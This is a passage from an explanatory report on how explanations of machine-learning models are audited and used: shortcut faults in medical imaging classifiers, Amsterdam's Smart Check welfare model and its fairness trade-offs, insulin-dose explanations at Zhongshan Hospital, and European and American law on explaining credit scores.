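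Several of the original teams had published saliency maps of their own networks for only one to three X-rays each and reported no shortcuts. When DeGrave and his co-authors rebuilt one of these networks, COVID-Net, it performed worse on the other dataset, like the rest. They could not tell whether the original check missed the fault because it covered too few images or because of its explanation method. A model can also be biased even when its maps look sensible. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the researchers still found bias from the choice of datasets.

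The audit may not have protected many patients. DeGrave said it was safe to assume that these networks were rarely or never used in clinical care (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### Generated images of skin lesions

Saliency maps are less useful for skin cancer because a lesion's colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same place, so a map can highlight the lesion without showing which of them mattered. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore audited five classifiers with counterfactual images. Two were smartphone apps for consumers. Another was an early version of ModelDerm, whose later version was approved for use in Europe. The other two were DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier,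 and a model designed like the winner of a competition. Developers of several other classifiers declined to share their models.

For each classifier, the researchers trained networks to redraw a photograph in two ways, so that the classifier would call one version benign and the other malignant. The training rewarded realistic images that stayed close to the original and discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Over thousands of images, their descriptions showed what each classifier tended to respond to.

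The most common difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. ModelDerm, however, associated it with harmless lesions in images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its training data included no such images. Some classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or how pink that skin was. For the competition-style model, the pinkness differed in 42% of the pairs.

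The pinkness often covered the whole image, so the researchers suspected that it came from lighting or camera settings. They tested this by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and those of Scanoma, one of the apps, more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The test is good confirmation because it used neither the image generator nor the dermatologists. But the researchers could not reliably change most other features, such as the pattern of pigment, without also changing something else, so the findings about those features rest mainly on the generated pairs.

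The malignant version in each pair often had darker surrounding skin. The classifiers may have rated lesions on dark skin as more dangerous, or they may have responded to shadows. The pairs cannot show which, because the generator can change skin tone and lighting at the same time. Even a response to lighting could disadvantage people with dark skin, because manufacturers often design cameras to reproduce light skin well.

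The audit shows how often a feature differed, not how strongly it affected a prediction. Dermatologists also can't report a pattern they don't notice or have no words for. All five classifiers performed poorly on a separate set of 282 images that weren't used to train any of them. The audit suggests possible reasons but does not show how many errors each caused.

### Missed faults and faults found without explanations

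Researchers have also found serious faults without using any explanation method. DeGrave's thesis describes an approved skin cancer classifier that responded to the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin, a fault researchers found by comparing its outputs before and after marking. Other researchers compared results between groups of patients and found that networks for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition.

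These checks work only if someone thinks of the ink or the drain beforehand, whereas generated images can suggest features that nobody had suspected. But neither audit included a second team with the same models, data and time but no explanations, so it is unclear how many of the faults could have been found without explanations. In the X-ray audit, the drop in performance would have been enough to keep the networks out of hospitals, but not to identify the markers.

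Estimating how many faults an audit missed is even harder. Stanford's *All Publications* lists a later study of DREAM, a technique that looks for the signals models use to predict demographic attributes from medical images. The signals it identified accounted for about 15% of the models' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology. The rest may come from harmless signals, but this evidence doesn't rule out faults among them.

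Two teams that audit a model independently could estimate how many faults they both missed, much as biologists estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all faults, the model has about 20, and both teams missed about six. But if both teams relied on saliency maps, they would probably overlook the same diffuse faults, and the estimate would be too low.

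Published cases are also a poor guide to how often audits succeed, because a team that finds a striking fault has more reason to publish than one that finds nothing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam chose a readable model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand applicants' bank records, summon them to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of incorrect applications and avoid discrimination.

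Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so its score was a sum of readable terms. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

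The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could repeat the investigators' mistakes. If staff had wrongly judged one group more often, the model could learn to predict more errors for that group. The city also admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

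The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
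| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labelled as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, making one row equal generally leaves another unequal. The difference between 47% and 60% may itself reflect past biased judgements. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

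### From the first test to the pilot

In 2022 the city ran the model on the previous year's applications, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

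The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50 such cases. Among applicants without the label, each of the 40 non-Western applicants counts as 1.25 and each of the 60 Western applicants as 0.83. The label then no longer depends on nationality in the reweighted data, so the trained model is less likely to rely on features that merely indicate nationality.

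After this change, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Some people doubted that better figures would make the system acceptable. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included people on benefits, asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that further testing could not answer. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised an objection that testing could answer when he warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against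 migrant women.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the share that found a problem was nearly the same as the caseworkers' share.

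The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, because the model was trained on data with a far higher share of suspicious cases than real applications. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations. The reversal of the nationality bias is harder to explain. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers over the same months, because the model had replaced their initial screening.

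Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and about 98 women, a 22% difference. A model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large in about one in seven such pilots. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% difference would arise by chance only about once in 30. Each count also depends on staff being right that there was nothing to investigate.

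In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Ending the pilot protected applicants from the model's errors, but it returned them to screening by caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch people the city had itself measured.

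### A readable model with unequal results

Because the model was readable, outsiders could check many of the city's statements about it. They could see the 15 features, confirm that gender and nationality were not among them, and follow how each feature changed a score. The journalists tested how the model assessed a hypothetical applicant. An applicant could have used the same information to dispute an incorrect address or asset figure.

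None of this revealed the bias. The model scores a given number of addresses the same way for women and men. It does not show whether women more often have the number of addresses that raises a score, or whether the women it flags have made mistakes. The city found the bias in 2022 and again in 2023 by counting wrong flags in each group, which would have worked equally well with a black box.

A readable model could still help explain the bias after someone has found it. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can average each term separately for wrongly flagged women and wrongly flagged men, then see which of the 15 features account for the difference. This requires the records of individual applicants, which European privacy law prevented the city from giving to the journalists.

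The Algorithm Register entry also shows why a claim of explainability cannot replace results. According to the entry, Smart Check makes clear which data led to a label and treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The first claim is consistent with the model's design, but the pilot results contradicted the second for gender and nationality. The entry now lists the system as out of use but still includes both claims.

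### What Amsterdam let outsiders check

Much of this is public because the city was unusually open. When Lighthouse Reports requested its documents, code and data in January 2023, the city surprised the journalists by complying immediately. Similar requests elsewhere had taken over a year. Rotterdam had told the journalists that it never ran code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

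Because the journalists could not receive personal records, they wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The city returned only totals, covering eight ways of grouping applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. From these totals, the journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city's own bias analysis had not examined. Other public offices could use the same method when privacy law prevents them from sharing records.

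But the journalists had to trust the city to run the tests and report the results correctly. They saw no sign of altered numbers, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those it had published. The journalists also could not answer de Zwart's question about migrant women, because they had totals for only one characteristic at a time, not for each combination of gender and background.

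### Insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital

Amsterdam used a readable model, while Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai added explanations to a neural network. In December 2022 the hospital introduced a system that recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians see the recommended dose and can click to list the ten items that supposedly influenced it most. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how these explanations were produced and tested on stored cases.

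The method is related to SHAP but also gives credit to pairs of features, such as yesterday's insulin dose and the blood sugar level that followed. It fits the explanation by weighted regression, as KernelSHAP does, but adds a penalty whenever the explanation conflicts with a clinical rule, for instance when a rise in blood sugar appears to lower the recommended dose. Three specialists reviewed the explanations and helped refine the rules until they considered the results medically sensible.

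After these changes, the program's top ten included 80.6% of the specialists' own main factors, up from 58.6%. The specialists judged 74.3% of items correct in feature, direction and size, up from 52.5%. Both figures measure plausibility. The penalties alter the explanation and leave the network unchanged, so they can hide a real fault. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after their insulin was cut from 6 units to 3. The first explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose, which the researchers called wrong. The final version showed it raising the dose. If the network had made that mistake, the first explanation was faithful, and a clinician would have needed to see it.

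In the test, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommendation and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the chosen doses with those of three specialists.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
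| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with both the recommendation and the explanation than alone, but not with the recommendation by itself. He and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. The direct comparison gives weaker support, since the change from 1.01 with the recommendation alone to 0.89 with the explanation added was not statistically significant. All the clinicians also went through the rounds in the same order, so by the third round they had already worked on the same cases twice. Accuracy improved significantly only for the four junior clinicians, although the junior and more senior groups both became more confident.

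He and colleagues also tried faulty explanations on ten cases. They shuffled the features and their effects at random, and specialists removed anything that might have been medically reasonable. On a score combining accuracy and confidence, these explanations reduced or reversed the benefit, especially for junior clinicians, so the clinicians were evidently paying attention to them. But the experiment compared sensible explanations with absurd ones, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would notice a sensible but false explanation.

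The specialists' doses are also an imperfect standard. The network learned from doses set by experts, and the explanations followed rules that experts had approved, so both should bring clinicians closer to expert opinion. The test did not measure whether this improved patients' blood sugar.

### Explanations in everyday use

Published medical models now often come with explanations, but this is weak evidence that anyone uses them in practice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in cardiac surgery, finds that researchers routinely report SHAP values. *Machine Learning in Myasthenia Gravis*, a review of research on a disease that weakens the muscles, concludes that most explanations in that field are still used for later analysis, not for decisions as they happen. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a typical example, provides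 a web tool with SHAP explanations but does not test how clinicians understand them, and it warns against using the tool to treat patients.

When researchers ask clinicians about explanations, they mostly learn whether the clinicians like them. Heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP displays, and many said the explanations matched their experience. Some found the labels unclear, and one did not know what a SHAP value was. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6, but the paper cautions that this is not evidence of a clinical benefit. Agreement with experience is also a weak reason to favor an explanation, because one that only confirms what a doctor expected gives little reason to reconsider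 a decision.

Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to know an AI's reasoning mainly when it disagreed with their own assessment. Zhongshan Hospital could check whether its clinicians behave this way, because they have to click to see an explanation. The hospital could record how often they click and whether they click more often when the recommended dose surprises them. It could also remove the explanation button on randomly chosen wards and compare patients' blood sugar between wards with and without it, to test whether the explanations improve treatment.

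## What courts and credit rules accept as an explanation

Zhongshan Hospital chose to offer its clinicians explanations, but lenders often have to give them because European and American law can entitle a refused applicant to reasons. Statutes and judgments show what institutions expect of those reasons.

### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because a credit bureau, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. She asked the bureau for its reasoning. The dispute led to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

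Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that is fully automated and seriously affects them. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

The Austrian bureau had told the customer a score and said it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". That score indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the bureau owed her a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough, so she went to court again.

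The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed her own data, the formula, the value the bureau had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the bureau would also have to list scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the bureau must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score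 the bureau gave her differed from the one behind the refusal, the bureau also had to explain why.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls it a good method. The Court said only that national judges could find this method sufficient, and did not require it.

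The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the decision was based on the information she received. It warned that otherwise companies could give false information and the right would be worthless. The CJEU answered that she could check her personal data under a separate right of access, but it did not say how she could check the explanation itself.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

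The bureau argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk. A judge can therefore obtain a formula that the applicant never sees, and could have an expert check the explanation against it.

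In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied this to another credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency claimed secrecy but did not specify which information was secret or submit it to the court despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. The agency had earlier said it held no specific scores for the complainant, but some emerged during the proceedings. The complaint dated from 2018.

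### What national courts have required since

The most specific order came from a regional court in Bavaria. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman whom several banks had refused consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000. The court ordered the defendant, which PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* identifies as SCHUFA, to list every item of data it had used for each disputed score and to state what the score would have been without that item.

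This is an ablation test, and removing one item at a time can hide the effect of similar items. Suppose a bureau deducts 100 points for unpaid bills, regardless of how many there are, and an applicant with three unpaid bills scores 700. Removing any one bill leaves the score at 700, so none of them seems to matter. The court anticipated this problem and ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that make no difference individually and to state the score without the whole group, which would be 800 in this example.

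However, the order covers only similar items. In the earlier example of an applicant with both a bankruptcy and arrears, the bureau could argue that the two are too different to group. The applicant would then receive a list of accurate numbers that shows neither reason.

The court expected this information to help people avoid behaviour that lowers their scores. But these scores describe changes to the file, not the effects of a person's actions. The court also awarded the woman €3,000 for feeling powerless because she did not know which data counted against her, although it thought she might well have been refused anyway. An explanation can therefore have legal value even if it would not have changed the decision, and experiments on decision accuracy do not measure that value.

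Austria's data protection authority also ruled that a credit bureau had unlawfully calculated and passed on a person's "RiskIndicator" by automated means, and had not provided the information the GDPR requires. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) published the decision.

Higher courts have since focused on who may demand an explanation. In a case before Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score and could have refused him payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. The lower court held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof required proof of an actual decision that had affected him. On the same day, it ruled in another case that the statistical parameters behind a score are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical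 credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules*.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a similar condition on 21 October 2026 but made it easier to meet. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, claimants must show that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that a refusal soon followed. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless evidence shows otherwise. The judges also found that letters SCHUFA sent in 2023, with tables of scores and probabilities, would not be an adequate explanation where the right to one applies.

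Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the four cases on Schufa's disclosure duties back to the appeal court in Dresden, which must now decide how far the explanation has to go, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*. The Dresden court had earlier held that people must be able to check their score for plausibility and errors, but need not be able to recalculate it, as ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch* reports.

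In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) objects that people can now find out how a credit bureau weights its criteria only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She wants citizens to be able to examine such systems beforehand. Since 20 November 2026, a new German law has required bureaus to disclose on request the scores of the past 12 months, the data used and the most influential criteria. She doubts the law will solve the problem, because it closely follows the GDPR's conditions.

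In March 2026, SCHUFA began replacing a score based on about 250 data attributes with a simpler one that awards points on 12 criteria, which people can add up themselves, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. Rudin recommends this remedy. No court had ordered the change, but a bureau that must explain its scores has an obvious reason to prefer a readable model. People can now catch arithmetical errors, though adding up the points does not tell them whether the points are justified.

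### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect, because it also applies when a loan officer reads a score and then makes the decision. It entitles a person to an explanation if three conditions are met:

- An organisation based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act.
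- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system, such as a bank or an employer, must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Annex III includes systems for credit scoring, hiring and determining eligibility for public benefits. It also lists critical infrastructure systems, but Article 86 excludes them. Most medical software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient generally cannot use Article 86 to request an explanation of a diagnosis.

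The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and lending law has some overlap. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that both the GDPR and Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive deal with automated assessments of creditworthiness.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in Annex III. It did not propose a new date for Article 86. The right to an explanation would then begin before the definition it depends on, and applicants might be unable to use it until that definition took effect. Anyone relying on Article 86 should check the current text of Article 113, which sets the Act's dates.

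### American adverse action notices

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, American lenders that refuse credit have had to tell the applicant why. The lender must give the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The official interpretation of the rules requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied", this wording requires explanations to be faithful. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

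Lenders can easily derive reasons from a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each entry. The interpretation describes two example methods and allows others. The lender can find where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or below the average for all applicants. A complex machine learning model may have no separate points for each entry, so lenders can instead use feature attributions and report the factors that pushed the score furthest towards refusal.

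In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the duty to send accurate notices applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance and a related 2023 circular in 2025, as Shanklin and colleagues report. In 2026 it also removed the effects test from its lending rules. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Lenders that use complex models must still send accurate notices and may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

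### One bank's way of choosing reasons

Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference profile among the factors, using Shapley's method.
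4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

This method is close to marginal SHAP but uses a single approved profile instead of random applicants. Shanklin and colleagues asked which of its design choices the law and the purpose of the notices can justify.

The reference profile can decide which reason comes first. Suppose the effects of credit history and debt simply add up, and each profile has these values on the log-odds scale, where more means a higher risk:

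| Factor | Applicant | Strong customer | Barely approved customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Existing debts | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Compared with the strong customer, her history adds 2.5 and her debts add 2.0, so a notice with one reason would name her history. Compared with the barely approved customer, her history adds 0.5 and her debts add 1.8, so the notice would name her debts. The second notice is more useful to her because the bank also lends to people with histories almost as short as hers.

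In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers use a favourable reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each input, although their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval limit, since the notice should show where the applicant fell short. One of the official example methods supports this, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules do not require it.

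Factors that act together pose a harder problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Reduction if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
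| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that record.

Ranking factors by the last column instead would fail when either of two bad entries alone is enough for the full penalty, because the notice would then include neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to divide joint effects among factors.

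The official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A notice with four reasons would include every factor in the table, including the one that may be wrong, regardless of its rank. For a model with more factors, a bank could check whether correcting any omitted factor would change the decision, and include that factor if so.

| Choice | What the American rules settle | What they leave open |
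|---|---|---|
| Which factors qualify | Only those the lender actually considered or scored | How to group inputs into factors |
| Reference profile | Two acceptable examples | Which profile to use |
| Number of reasons | No principal reason may be left out | Where to draw the line |
| Ranking | The reasons must be the principal ones | How to divide joint effects |

The bank cannot use a faithfulness measure to make these choices. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the procedure always selects the notice that scores best on one such measure. This measure tests whether replacing factors with their reference values lowers the risk score further when more of the replaced factors are named in the notice. A high score on it would therefore not be independent evidence that the bank had found the principal reasons.

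### Whether the methods meet the legal duties

Some researchers doubt that current post hoc methods can satisfy such laws. Günther and colleagues argue that local explanations of complex models can be uninformative, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, raise a similar objection to the CJEU's suggestion, which is that a scoring company can select the counterfactuals that present its decision most favourably, and outsiders without access to the model cannot easily notice. They also criticise the Court for treating a formula as useless because the applicant could not follow it. They argue that an expert could examine it for her. They propose a neutral body, probably a public one, that would have access to the model and produce standardised explanations.

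The opposing view is that the law requires reasons people can contest, not a full account of the model. The CJEU says the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and challenge the decision. American applicants are not entitled to know how a factor counted against them. On this reading, the informativeness theorem sets a higher standard than the law does. An applicant whose letter correctly names arrears as decisive can dispute them if they are not hers, even though she learns little about how the model treats anyone else.

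This second view fits the legal texts better, and existing methods can provide some of what they require. A correct counterfactual is a true statement about the model, and a list of the data used lets the applicant look for errors. But both legal systems also require the stated reasons to be true, and a refused applicant can rarely check that. The CJEU's procedure gives judges access to the method, but only after someone brings a case. Langenbucher and Bauer's neutral body would not depend on individual lawsuits.

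In the Bayreuth case, the woman claimed that SCHUFA used her age and sex to calculate her score. SCHUFA replied that it used them only to identify her. The court heard her, took no other evidence, and dismissed this part of her claim. An expert with access to the model could have tested it by changing those two entries and recalculating the score.
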